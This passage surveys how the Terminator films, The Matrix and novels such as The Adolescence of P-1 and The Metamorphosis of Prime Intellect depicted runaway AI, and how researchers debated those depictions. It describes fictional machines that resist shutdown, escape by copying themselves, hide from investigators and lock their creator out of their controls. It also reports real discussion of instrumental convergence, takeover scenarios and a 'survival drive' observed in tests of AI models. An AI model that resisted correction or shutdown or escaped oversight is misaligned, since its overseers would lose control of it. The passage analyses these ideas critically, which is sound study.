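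Cameron had a draft of *The Terminator* before Reagan's speech and DARPA's plan, so neither could have prompted the story. The idea came from a dream he had when he fell ill in Rome while working on *Piranha II*, a cheap horror film released in 1982. He dreamed of a metal torso dragging itself out of an explosion with kitchen knives in its hands. The story began with this robot, and he added the computer to explain who had sent it. He sold the rights to the producer Gale Anne Hurd for one dollar on condition that he would direct.

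In the finished film, people in 2029 are about to win a war against the machines. The enemy computer, Skynet, sends a cyborg back to 1984 to kill Sarah Connor, whose son John will lead the human side. Arnold Schwarzenegger plays this Terminator, a metal skeleton covered in living flesh. John sends back a soldier, Kyle Reese, to protect Sarah. Reese and Sarah fall in love and conceive John. Reese dies, and Sarah crushes what remains of the Terminator in a hydraulic press.

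*The Terminator* cost $6.4 million and took $78 million worldwide. Its distributor, Orion, had expected little from it. Janet Maslin of the *New York Times* praised it as "a B-movie with flair", and *Variety* praised it as a "cinematic comic book".

Harlan Ellison thought Cameron had copied "Soldier", a 1964 episode of *The Outer Limits* that Ellison had adapted from his own story, in *The Terminator*. In the episode, two enemy soldiers from a distant future land in the present and continue their fight. Orion paid Ellison a settlement and added an acknowledgement of his works to the film's credits. Cameron always rejected the claim and resented the settlement. Ellison had also written about a hateful computer in "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", but his complaint wasn't based on that story.

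### What the films say about Skynet

Reese tells Sarah about Skynet while they hide in a parked car. He describes new, powerful defence network computers, "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all". People say the system "got smart". Then it saw everyone as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side", and "decided our fate ...", choosing extermination. It started a nuclear war, and its machines rounded up the survivors and put them in camps.

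Reese was born after the war, so he is repeating what he has heard. He doesn't say why the computer treated people as a threat or whether it was conscious, and he doesn't mention anyone trying to switch it off. Skynet was built to identify enemies, and the phrase about the other side suggests that it kept doing so but no longer distinguished between the two sides. A viewer could interpret this as a weapon malfunction as easily as a rebellion.

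Most of what people remember about Skynet comes from *Terminator 2: Judgment Day*, which Cameron released in July 1991. The future John Connor has captured and reprogrammed a second Terminator, again played by Schwarzenegger, and sent it back to protect him as a boy. It tells Sarah how the war will start. Cyberdyne Systems, the company that makes the computers, becomes the military's largest supplier, and its machines fly stealth bombers perfectly without crews. Congress passes a bill to fund Skynet, which goes online on 4 August 1997. The military removes human decisions from strategic defence. Skynet starts to learn "at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware at 2:14 in the morning on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet responds by firing its missiles at Russia, because it knows that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home, and three billion people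 die.

In Reese's account in the 1984 film, the computer condemns humanity without provocation, whereas in the 1991 film it defends itself against people who are trying to shut it down. Researchers have since argued over how closely this self-defence resembles the alignment problem. More people are also to blame in the 1991 version. Legislators vote for the system, generals trust it because the bombers performed so well, and the engineer Miles Dyson works from a damaged chip that Cyberdyne recovered from the first Terminator. He once asked where the chip came from, and his employers told him not to ask. The remark about the computer's learning is the closest either film comes to Good's idea of a machine that rapidly outgrows its makers. The account is weakest on self-awareness, which the script treats as the trigger for the conflict without explaining how the operators could detect it.

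*Terminator 2* explores its robots in more depth than Skynet. Young John orders his Terminator not to kill anyone. It agrees, shoots a security guard in both legs and reports that he'll live. The scene is played as a joke, but it is also a small example of a machine obeying the wording of an order. In a scene that Cameron cut from the cinema version and later restored, the Terminator explains that Skynet turns off learning in its soldiers' chips when it sends them out alone, because it doesn't trust them to think for themselves. Sarah and John change the setting, and by the end the robot understands why people cry. The most popular film in the series is therefore partly about a dangerous machine that turns out well because people give it better instructions and then let it learn.

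### Why the robot became the picture

Reese takes about 50 words to explain what Skynet was and why it attacked, in a 107-minute film. The timetable in the sequel takes about 100 words, in a 137-minute film. Nearly everything else on screen is chase, gunfire and machinery. Skynet has no face, voice or location in either film and didn't get a face until 2009, so anyone illustrating an article about it had only the robots to use.

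The robots looked superb on screen. Probably the best-remembered shot in the first film shows the Terminator, its flesh burnt away, rising from the flames as a chrome skeleton with red eyes. Cameron had dreamed a very similar image. The sequel opens with rows of these skeletons advancing over a field of human skulls. *Terminator 2* was the highest-grossing film of 1991, taking about $520 million worldwide and selling nearly 50 million tickets in the United States and Canada. By then Schwarzenegger was one of the most famous actors in the world, and his face and the metal skull beneath it sold videos, toys and, from 1996, a theme-park ride.

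The image of the robot skeleton misrepresents the danger even as the films describe it. Skynet kills three billion people with ordinary nuclear missiles, under authority that a government gave it, and only later builds Terminators to deal with the survivors. A viewer who remembers only the robot will imagine a physical threat that a person might outrun or crush in a press. That viewer will overlook the decision to automate the missiles, which is the only part of the story that anyone could have carried out in 1984 or 1991.

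This may be why nobody tells a story about *The Terminator* like the one about Reagan and *WarGames*. After seeing *WarGames*, a general could check whether an outsider could get into a military computer by telephone. The plot of *The Terminator* depends on time travel, so it gave officials no similar question to investigate.

### Later versions of Skynet, and The Matrix

Other directors made the four later films, and each updated Skynet. In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), the Air Force owns Skynet and a virus is spreading through the world's computers. Under pressure from his superiors, a general releases Skynet onto the military network to destroy the virus, which turns out to be Skynet itself. For the first time in the series, the machine gains power by creating an emergency that only it seems able to solve. It also now runs as software on thousands of machines, so the heroes,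 who planned to blow it up, find no central computer to destroy.

In *Terminator Salvation* (2009), which is set after the war, Skynet talks to a prisoner from a screen, using the faces of people he has known, mainly a woman played by Helena Bonham Carter. In *Terminator Genisys* (2015), Skynet is a consumer operating system that will link everyone's devices, and the public is counting down to its release. It also has a body, played by Matt Smith, and complains that people won't accept that its existence is inevitable. In *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), the heroes of the second film did prevent Skynet, but somebody else has built Legion, a cyberwarfare system that does much the same thing. The animated series *Terminator Zero* (2024) returns to 1997, where a Japanese scientist builds a rival AI to protect people from Skynet, without being sure that it will want to.

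Skynet's means of escape changes with the technology of the day, from a defence mainframe to a virus and then an app, but its motive stays much the same. It still treats people as a threat, and the later scripts give it more dialogue but no better reasons. *Dark Fate* comes closest to a new idea, that stopping one project achieves little if others are free to build the same thing, but the film spends only a few lines on this before returning to the chase.

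Lana and Lilly Wachowski's *The Matrix* (1999) was the other great success of the period about a war with machines. Unlike Skynet, which tries to exterminate people, its machines need them alive. They keep people in pods, harvest their heat and electricity, and occupy their minds with a simulation of life in 1999. The rebel leader Morpheus admits that nobody knows which side started the war, but says that humans blackened the sky to cut the machines off from solar power. "The Second Renaissance", a two-part animated prequel from 2003, puts far more of the blame on people. In it, the machines begin as ill-treated servants, found their own country and ask to join the United Nations, and human governments bomb them. The energy premise is weak, because a body gives off less energy than its food contains and the machines would do better to burn the food. Morpheus also says that they have a form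 of fusion, which would make the people unnecessary. According to an often repeated but poorly documented account, the Wachowskis first wanted the machines to use human brains as processors, which would have given them a reason to keep people alive, but the studio thought audiences would find this confusing.

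## Novels and novellas of sentient and runaway computers, 1972 to 2005

The *Terminator* films spend only a few lines on Skynet's motives, but Koontz gave the computer in *Demon Seed* whole chapters. Other writers also used the space to let a machine explain itself, misread people and change its mind. Some of them had worked in computing. Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, and Charles Stross had been a programmer.

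### Machines that grow up

David Gerrold's *When HARLIE Was One* (1972) is mostly conversation. HARLIE is a young, company-owned artificial mind, and the psychologist David Auberson is raising it. Gerrold shows that it is sentient by letting it talk. It jokes, scrambles its own senses for the experience and asks Auberson what love is. The directors want to switch it off because it earns nothing, so HARLIE designs a far larger machine, the Graphic Omniscient Device or G.O.D., and gets the company to back it. The threat is dependence rather than extinction, since Auberson comes to suspect that HARLIE designed the G.O.D. so that people would always need HARLIE to run it. Much of the blame lies with the directors, who created a mind and then made its survival depend on profit.

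Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) goes into more detail about how a program might escape. Gregory Burgess, a student at the University of Waterloo in Canada, writes a program that follows telecommunications links to other computers, breaks in, and copies itself and everything it has learned from failed attempts. The university expels him when it finds out. He rents time on commercial machines, teaches the program to avoid detection and, once it starts to spread, sends a second program to kill it. The original program stops responding, and he assumes it is gone.

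Three years later P-1 contacts Burgess. It now runs on about 20,000 mainframes, almost every computer in the United States. Their combined memory is less than that of an ordinary phone today. P-1 tells Burgess that its drive to find more machines acted like hunger and its drive to hide acted like fear, and that with enough memory the two drives made it self-aware. Unlike the cataloguing machine in the library example, P-1 has no other job for these aims to serve. Burgess programmed both directly, and LeCun thinks a machine would come to protect itself only if someone did that.

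P-1 decides that a Navy investigator is dangerous and kills him by altering a flight controller's screen so that his plane crashes. Later, when soldiers attack the building that houses it, P-1 lets them in to avoid more deaths, then blows up the building after they kill Burgess. Burgess is responsible for releasing P-1, but the army's attack causes the final disaster. *BYTE* magazine complained in 1981 that no mind could run on IBM mainframes of the 1970s. That criticism of P-1's sentience was fair, but its ability to copy itself was realistic. In 1988 another student's self-copying program disabled thousands of computers on the early internet.

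In Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981), hackers meet in a shared virtual world and hide their legal names from the government and one another. One of them, the Mailman, never appears and answers messages only after a long delay. It recruits other hackers with promises of power and seems to be taking over governments through their computers. The Mailman turns out to be a security program that American government researchers had abandoned and accidentally left running. It answers slowly because, although it has grown a great deal, it still needs hours to compose a few moments of convincing human talk. Vinge leaves open whether the Mailman is conscious, but it is dangerous either way. Two of the hackers seize much of the world's computing power to destroy it, and for a while nobody could have stopped them either.

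### A law that forbids doing nothing

Isaac Asimov set out his Three Laws of Robotics in the story "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Asimov mainly used the laws to generate plots, though people often cite them as a proposal for safe machines. In "Runaround", a robot on Mercury keeps circling a pool of selenium because a casual order pulls it forward while an unusually strong instinct for self-protection pushes it back. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), computers that run the world's economy quietly ruin the careers of a few opponents for humanity's good.

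In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, Williams gives the same laws to a computer and then removes the limits on its power. He wrote most of the novel in the mid-1990s and put it online in 2002. Lawrence, a computer scientist, has built the laws so deeply into his machines that nobody can remove them to make the machines guide missiles. A chip company pays for the largest one, Prime Intellect. When a gunman opens fire at a television appearance, Prime Intellect refuses to appear in public with Lawrence again, even when ordered to, because the First Law outranks the Second. Lawrence could remove the link it has made between television and snipers, but he is too proud of it to interfere.

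The company threatens to close the project. Looking for a discovery valuable enough to save it, Prime Intellect studies a strange physical effect that its chips use and learns to move matter at will. Lawrence hurriedly adds restrictions. The machine accepts bans on altering people without their permission and on reading their minds to predict what they will do, but it rejects a ban on changing their surroundings without permission. By then it is keeping Caroline Hubert's heart beating in a nearby hospital, where a nurse has given the 106-year-old cancer patient too much morphine. The rejected ban would have required it to let her die, which the First Law forbids. The ban on altering people doesn't stop the treatment, presumably because Lawrence ranked altering someone without permission as less serious than causing a death.

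Prime Intellect cannot watch Caroline and study medicine at the same time, so it copies its circuits into spare silicon, and the first block is nearly ten times as powerful as the original machine. It then reads a medical encyclopaedia and learns that Caroline's underlying problem is old age, which will kill everyone. The law that made it rescue her now applies to the whole species. It has already replaced every radioactive atom on Earth with a harmless one, eliminating nuclear weapons without anyone's agreement. Lawrence could have tried cutting the power early on, but he can't bring himself to do it because he loves what he has made.

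Centuries later, Williams has Lawrence explain the arithmetic to Caroline. For each law, the machine calculates a fraction called the Action Potential:

Action Potential = impact of acting ÷ impact of not acting

The machine has to act whenever the fraction falls below one, so the rule has no natural stopping point. A machine that can do nothing about old age has no action to weigh. Once it can repair any cell, acting does almost no harm while waiting lets someone die, so the fraction drops close to zero. Each gain in power obliges the machine to prevent more of the world's misfortunes, and gaining power is itself a good way to prevent harm. The calculation gives little weight to people's wish to run their own lives.

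In the resulting event, called the Change, Prime Intellect moves humanity into a simulated world where it can revive the dead at once. It acts on its own initiative and against Lawrence's wishes. It also shuts down four hundred worlds of alien life, because aliens might one day threaten people and Lawrence's definition of "human" excludes them. Lawrence can't correct any of this, because the machine locked him out of its controls while treating Caroline and fears the consequences of letting him back in. Most people are glad to be rid of pain and death, but Caroline hates the new world because she has nothing left to struggle against. Others have the machine stimulate their brains' pleasure centres and never do anything else again, and the Second Law obliges it to help them.

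After nearly six hundred years, Caroline tells Prime Intellect that everyone will eventually choose permanent pleasure and stop being human, so the Change will have caused more deaths than it prevented. As she talks, the Action Potential for reversing the Change falls from 4.6 to 1.12. When Lawrence says he agrees and asks for the pleasure treatment himself, the figure falls to 0.999. Prime Intellect breaks down, leaving Caroline and Lawrence alone on an Earth with no trace of civilization.

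In a later commentary, *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams calls Lawrence "especially culpable" because his design would have allowed a better ethical system and because he let the machine get out of control when he might have stopped it. Williams thinks the laws fail because they are framed around people's immediate desires and don't separate short-term goals from ultimate ones. He is right, but the lockout matters at least as much. If Prime Intellect had kept accepting corrections, Lawrence could have spent those six centuries repairing his mistake.

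The scale of the disaster depends on invented physics. In *Technical Background*, Williams explains that he assumed the universe is a big computer, which is why his machine can rewrite it. He expects a real superintelligence to run into limits well before that point and to make mistakes.

### Minds too clever to write

Prose allowed Williams to tell readers what Prime Intellect thinks and feels. It is curious but cannot feel rage, envy or fear. Vinge doubted that anyone could convincingly portray the thoughts and feelings of a mind far above the human level. As a young writer, he had suggested a story about a person with greatly amplified intelligence to the editor John W. Campbell, who replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. A writer would need to be as clever as such a mind to know what it would say next. *Prime Intellect* rather supports Campbell's view, because the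 machine sounds like a bright apprentice when it thinks, "I'm getting the hang of this", while removing morphine from Caroline's body molecule by molecule.

Vinge thought this problem would arise in the real future as well as in stories. He sketched the idea in a 1983 column for the magazine *Omni* and developed it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this event the singularity, meaning a point beyond which existing ways of understanding the world stop working.

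Vinge's essay builds on Good's argument about machines that design better machines, but rejects his hope that the result would stay docile. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He didn't think confinement would work either, because a mind that ran a million times faster than its guards would have years to come up with advice that happened to set it free. He also argued that any rules like Asimov's laws, if strict enough to be effective, would make a machine less capable, so competition would favour machines without them. Williams's novel raises a different objection to such rules, since Prime Intellect obeys its rules and they drive it to become more powerful.

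Vinge also cited the experience of his fellow science fiction writers as evidence. He wrote that those who tried to extrapolate technology carefully increasingly felt that an opaque wall stood across the future. He was relying on what writers had failed to imagine rather than on events they had invented. This is still weak evidence, because writers may get stuck either because a superhuman mind is unknowable or because readers want characters they can recognize.

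Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) gets around the difficulty of writing about a future with superintelligent minds by changing the laws of nature. Its galaxy is divided into zones that limit how intelligent anything inside them can be, so people and aliens of roughly human ability can have adventures in one region while godlike minds, called Powers, live in another. Human researchers near the boundary open an archive billions of years old, hoping to get rich, and believe they have isolated it from their other systems. They wake a Power, later known as the Blight, which takes over whole civilizations and controls people's bodies. Readers glimpse its growth in the prologue, but afterward they see mainly its effects, through frightened messages on a galactic network and the people it controls. The Blight is plainly a mind, but Vinge shows little of its thinking. The weapon that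 stops it spreads the slower zone across a large part of the galaxy and wrecks many innocent worlds.

Some of Vinge's readers thought he had overstated how unknowable superhuman minds would be. In September 1998 he joined a debate on an email list for people interested in transforming human nature through technology. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) preserve fifteen selected posts from it. The programmer Hal Finney opened the debate by asking whether posthumans would be understandable, and he questioned the popular analogy that they would be as far above people as people are above much simpler creatures. A good reply to Vinge is that a spectator who can't predict a chess grandmaster's moves against a beginner can still safely predict who will win. Instrumental convergence is a similar kind of claim, since it predicts that a machine will seek resources but not how.

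### A catastrophe without a culprit

Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), assembled from nine linked stories, follows three generations of a family through a singularity. The singularity comes from growing computing power, not from a single machine escaping. Copied human minds and companies run by software begin to trade with one another too fast for anyone to follow. People can compete only by altering their own minds until little that is human remains. The posthumans that win take apart the inner planets to build more computers, and the surviving humans have to leave. Stross has since compared humanity's position in the book to the dodo's.

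Some of the new minds are clearly sentient. Early on, uploaded lobsters telephone the hero, Manfred Macx, and ask for help escaping from people. His robot cat, Aineko, becomes more intelligent with each upgrade and manipulates the family for decades while they go on treating it as a pet. It is much less clear whether the dominant traders have anything like an inner life. They outcompete people without hating or fearing them or carrying out anyone's orders, so none of the four dangers quite fits them. Macx is partly responsible, since he gives away inventions that speed up the process, but stopping him would have made little difference. Because the book has no villain to switch off, it is harder to film than *The Terminator* and perhaps more useful as a warning.

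### Who read them

Reliable sales figures for most of these books are hard to find, but the numbers for *Prime Intellect* suggest their scale. A publisher's blurb on the Tattered Cover bookshop's page for *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* claims more than 10,000 downloads since the book's free release, which it dates to January 2003. Williams, in *So what happend to the Transmigration?*, recalls receiving hundreds of emails in the first months. *Terminator 2* sold about 5,000 cinema tickets in the United States and Canada for each of those downloads. The novel's readership must be larger than the download count, since people could also read it on its website and the blurb is old, but it would have to be hundreds of times larger to compare with the film's audience.

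The other books reached more people through ordinary publishing, mostly science fiction readers. Gerrold's novel was a finalist for both the Hugo and the Nebula, the field's main awards, and *A Fire Upon the Deep* shared the Hugo. *P-1* became a Canadian television film, *Hide and Seek*, in 1984. Stross released *Accelerando* as a free e-book when it came out in print. None of the six became a major film, so people who learned about runaway computers only from films would have missed them.

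Specialists read these stories. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote an afterword for a 1984 edition of *True Names*. In 2004 Marc Donner reviewed *Prime Intellect* for *IEEE Security & Privacy*, a magazine for computer security professionals. He thought it flawed but ranked it among the more important works of fiction about the singularity. Yudkowsky took part in the 1998 debate with Vinge and later staged the AI-box conversations. He has credited a passage in one of Vinge's story collections with setting the course of his career.

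## Researchers against the Terminator image, and their critics, 2000 to 2022

Yudkowsky came to AI partly through Vinge's fiction, but by 2007, when few people worked on the risk from superintelligence, he was warning people not to start from science fiction when they thought about AI. He wrote that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time the first reply mentioned the Terminator films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

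In a 2002 paper on the ways humanity might die out, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without a successor. He thought this might be much more probable than human heroes driving off an army of robots, but said it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

### The argument from fictional evidence

In an essay published on 16 October 2007, Yudkowsky called the mistake generalizing from fictional evidence. MinibearRex (2011) reposted a short summary of the essay in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence*. The summary describes fiction as a data set that is "not at all representative of the real world", because writers invent and select its contents to make a story.

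Yudkowsky thought that knowing films favour heroes and narrow escapes doesn't solve the problem, because a storyteller also can't express uncertainty. A novelist has to decide whether the stock market rises, and can't give it a 60 per cent chance of rising as an analyst can. He illustrated this with a parody in which a space hero's weapon has a 30 per cent chance of being a titanium sword, a 20 per cent chance of being a crowbar, and a 45 per cent chance of being a black disc from the ruins of Stonehenge.

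A plot also combines many guesses. If a story depends on ten separate details and each has an even chance of being right, the whole story has about one chance in a thousand. Yudkowsky argued that most of the work of forecasting is finding the few possibilities that deserve attention among an enormous number that don't. In his view, anyone who begins by asking whether machines will keep people in pods, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped that work, even if they answer "no", because a screenwriter chose the question.

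Yudkowsky didn't think viewers took the films for prophecy, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's attack. But when someone raised the subject of a very intelligent machine, people would ask, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?", as though the film's war were a real precedent. Discussions that start there tend to turn to who would win, and are less likely to cover the many kinds of machine mind that people might build or how much depends on the way they build the first one. Yudkowsky admitted that he had also treated fiction as fact. He had once defended a Vinge character as unimpressive only because the character had lost most of his hardware, and then remembered that the character was fictional.

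The logical half of Yudkowsky's argument is hard to dispute, but the psychological half needed more evidence than he gave. People's estimates drift toward the first figure they hear. Psychologists have reproduced this effect, called anchoring, many times, though mostly with numbers. Yudkowsky inferred what a two-hour film might do from experiments in which glimpsing a single word swayed people's judgements, and psychologists have since failed to reproduce several well-known results of that kind.

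Critics also suspected him of inconsistency. *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), a post on a blog that often attacked Yudkowsky and his allies, quotes a reader who mocked the rejection of fiction as the "latest gambit" of hard-core futurists. These futurists did tell stories themselves. City AM's *Malevolent superintelligence?* dismisses Bostrom's best-known example, a machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips, as "very early science fiction indeed", taken from a 1797 poem about a sorcerer's apprentice. The comparison is apt because the apprentice's broom also follows its orders too well, but Bostrom used the paperclips to illustrate reasoning that a reader can check without them.

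A reader of the 2007 essay asked whether he could still cite Williams's Prime Intellect as an example of how rules can fail when conditions change. Another reader replied that the vivid example would make the problem clearer, but would also make that particular failure seem more likely than it is. This reply seems about right, and it allows more use of fiction than Yudkowsky's essay does.

The political scientist Daniel Drezner is more forgiving of the public. He points out in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that there are very few historical cases of a new technology threatening everyone, so people use fictional ones instead. Experts do this too, and one of his examples is Ian Hogarth, co-author of an annual report on the state of AI, who drew on *Jurassic Park* in an essay warning about "God-like AI".

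### A Terminator on every article

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had the same trouble with the press. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures programme, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that at first "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". She may be exaggerating, but Yudkowsky also told the writer Sam Harris in 2018 that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who put the Terminator on every article. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a report by Britain's national academy of sciences and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, calls the Terminator the "image of choice" for many British news outlets when they discuss AI safety. It attributes this to deadlines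 and the need for advertising income, which favour familiar, sensational pictures.

Headlines could be as alarming as the pictures. In January 2015 the institute published an open letter on building safety into AI systems. In *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*, Popular Science called the letter "remarkably even-handed" and attacked CNET and BBC News for their headlines about it.

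The Future of Life Institute set out its own position in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, a web page for general readers. It jokes that articles illustrated with an armed robot are rather impressive, because they sum up so neatly what AI researchers don't worry about. It lists three misconceptions: that the danger comes from consciousness, from evil or from robots. It says the real worry is a very competent machine with the wrong goals, and compares such a machine to people who flood an ants' nest by building a dam, though they don't hate the ants.

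The same page recommends Stuart Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us* (2014), which opens with a Terminator shooting its way into a university computer department to destroy a program on a laptop. The program asks the Terminator to wait and offers to help its master. Armstrong used the film's fame to draw readers' attention to a different danger, a mind that gets what it wants by making offers.

Scientists who thought an AI takeover was a fantasy also disliked the image. In September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in *Scientific American*, arguing that worry about a takeover distracts people from more likely problems, such as AI weapons and lost jobs. *Terminator: Dark Fate* came out a few weeks later. BBC News' *Why Terminator* reported that researchers at Cambridge, Facebook and Amazon feared the film would mislead the public, and the World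 Economic Forum's *Return of the killer robots* (2019) repeated the BBC's question of whether it might do for AI what *Jaws* did for sharks. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio told the BBC that the films don't fit what researchers know about how AI systems are built. He still had some concern about the danger, and later founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI safety.

Yudkowsky and the Future of Life Institute thought the Terminator made a real danger look silly, while LeCun and Zador thought such stories made people see an imaginary danger as likely. Both effects could have occurred in different viewers. Neither group offered measurements, so their complaints are better evidence of what irritated experts than of how the films affected the public.

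### Testing the complaints against the plot

The most common complaint about *The Terminator*, that its machines hate people, is wrong. The journalist Kelsey Piper, on the podcast *The Weeds* in March 2021, blamed fiction in which "the robots develop a deep loathing for humanity" for damaging work on AI risk. But in the film, Reese says the robot feels no pity, remorse or fear, and Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat. Reason (2024) gives the same motive, in an article that otherwise accuses the films of misrepresenting AI. Viewers may be remembering *The Matrix*, in which an agent of the machines calls humanity a plague. They may also be remembering the Terminator's grinning skull and red eyes, which look hateful.

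The complaint about consciousness has more support. The Future of Life Institute argues that a pedestrian struck by a driverless car is no better off if the car felt nothing. The 1984 film doesn't mention consciousness, but people remember the self-aware Skynet of the sequel. Reason, for instance, describes Skynet as a military AI that achieves sentience. Even in the sequel, though, Skynet is resisting a shutdown, which wouldn't require consciousness. National Geographic reports that many experts think AI tools don't need to be sentient to be disruptively smart.

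The complaint about robots fits what the films show but not their plot, in which Skynet does its worst damage with missiles. According to the Royal Society report, fiction prefers machines in human form because people take themselves as the model of intelligence and imagine machines doing human jobs, and because film needs bodies for actors to play. This preference can mislead viewers about where the danger would come from. The Future of Life Institute says a superintelligence would need only an internet connection to cause harm, because it could outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders and pay people to do its work.

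The most damaging complaint about The Terminator is that people can win the war, as they are about to do in 2029 in the first film. Yudkowsky expected a real superintelligence to defeat humanity almost at once, by means that people might not foresee. If he was right, the film misleads viewers about the remedy as well as the odds. John Connor has decades to learn how the machines fight and to correct the mistakes of 1997, while the researchers who worry most about alignment think people may have to solve it before they switch the machine on.

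### The case for the comparison

In 2022 skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that researchers should stop denying that AI risk resembles *The Terminator*. Matt Yglesias, the host of *The Weeds*, had played Kelsey Piper a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked whether the danger was "for real". She said AI risk didn't look much like the film. skluug would have answered that the danger was real, apart from the time travel.

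The argument rests on the claims that people may one day create AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. skluug thinks these claims explain both why the danger is worth taking seriously and why writers keep inventing stories about it. A person who asks whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* is asking whether machines might wipe people out, not whether a cyborg will arrive from the future. An expert who believes they might, but says no, has given a misleading answer. The denial may also backfire, because a listener who is told that the danger is nothing like the film, and then hears a description of machines killing everyone, will wonder what the expert is trying to hide.

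skluug also shows that the wish to avoid the comparison can distort an account of the real argument. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described two ways in which AI might end in disaster. In the second, AI systems seek influence because it helps with almost any goal, and people lose control when many of those systems fail together. A Vox article, which promised that AI disaster would be creepier than the Terminator, explained this influence mainly as skill at persuading people. Christiano replied that he had meant to include control of the military as a central example, and that his second scenario "really is more like Terminator".

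The case from political strategy is less convincing. skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on work to address the asteroid threat, which gained steady support from American politicians after a comet struck Jupiter in 1994 and two films about collisions with Earth, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, came out in 1998. But astronomers had been asking for a search programme before either film, and anyone could see the marks on Jupiter in photographs. Ord was not optimistic that work on other risks could gain support in the same way.

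Readers of the post objected that, even if the comparison is honest, someone who hears "yes, like *The Terminator*" will probably picture a robot walking over skulls, and may assume that the speaker got the idea from a film. Engineers and officials, whose help matters most, may stop listening. The writer later agreed that it had been too idealistic to call the denials fundamentally dishonest, because a busy listener may never hear the explanation that would correct a first impression. One reader reported that mentioning the film had instead made the risk feel more real to his listeners, who easily set aside the time travel. He said he had repeated the usual complaints about Skynet for years before watching *Terminator 2*, and was embarrassed by how well it matched his own worries.

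*The Terminator* comes close to the concern about AI risk in its premise, in which a government gives an automated system control of its weapons and the system treats the people who could stop it as obstacles. The film is wrong about most of what follows, including the robots, the long war and the human victory.

### What Skynet wants

skluug goes a step further and describes the plot as "actually one of instrumental convergence". Whether that is true depends on why Skynet protects itself, which researchers were arguing about in general terms in 2019. LeCun and Zador based their view that machines have no built-in drive to survive on evolution, which gave animals that instinct but played no part in making AI. Intelligence by itself, they added, creates no wish to dominate anyone.

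The article's title was about the Terminator, but the online argument that followed was about instrumental convergence, as The Next Web (2019) explained. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave an example much like the library machine, in which a machine rewarded only for fetching coffee presses a button to disable a person who might switch it off. LeCun answered that this would matter only if people clever enough to build superintelligent machines were "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them such goals without safeguards. By then, the two disagreed less about the logic than about how hard the safeguards would be to build.

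Russell's machine protects itself because it must survive to achieve another goal. The Terminator films never show what else Skynet wants. In the 1991 film, it becomes self-aware and fights for its life much as an animal would, which is the instinct that LeCun and Zador say a machine won't have. In Reese's version, it could equally be a malfunctioning weapon. Either version fits instrumental convergence if the viewer supplies a goal that Skynet must survive to achieve. So skluug is right that Skynet acts from a perceived threat rather than hatred, but overstates how much of the alignment argument is in the film.

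More recent tests of AI models come closer to Russell's example. Vice reports that researchers at Palisade, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, use the term "survival drive" for a tendency of models to put their continued existence first so that they can complete a task.

### What the extremes crowd out

Literary and cultural scholars were more interested in why stories about AI so often ended in paradise or ruin than in whether Skynet was realistic. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope AI will let them live much longer, but fear they will lose their identity in the process, like the altered minds in *Accelerando*. They hope for a life without work, but fear becoming useless, like the people whom Williamson's robots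 protect from every activity. They hope machines will satisfy their desires, but fear they may no longer need one another, like those who choose permanent pleasure in *Prime Intellect*. They also hope for power over others, but fear the machine will turn on its owners, as Skynet does.

Cave and Dihal argue that control links each hope for AI to a corresponding fear. Dihal has since explained in a lecture that people's hopes for AI require machines with humanlike qualities, which would also give the machines enough independence to refuse. This explains well why the stories come in pairs, but it explains less about the danger that worries Russell, since the coffee machine in his example never refuses its task. Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan later used the same scheme in *Scary Robots*, a survey of the British public.

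The Royal Society report grew out of four workshops with more than 150 participants between May 2017 and May 2018. Its main concern is that false fears may push ordinary problems out of public debate because they are harder to turn into a gripping story. These problems include biased or inaccurate decisions by software, the loss of privacy, and breakdowns in digital infrastructure. According to the report, even the debate about jobs goes wrong if people picture only robots replacing workers and overlook new kinds of business that change the work itself. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), which announced the report, warned of significant consequences for research, funding and regulation.

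These are reasonable suspicions, but the report collects the views of workshop participants and doesn't measure the effect of any film. It also includes evidence on the other side. Some participants who had followed the debate over nuclear power said that fear had partly helped, because it led engineers to build safety into their work from the start. The report doesn't propose getting rid of the Terminator. It describes trying to control public stories as both impossible and undesirable, and suggests that researchers use famous films to introduce the subject and then explain what is implausible about them, which is close to what Armstrong had done.

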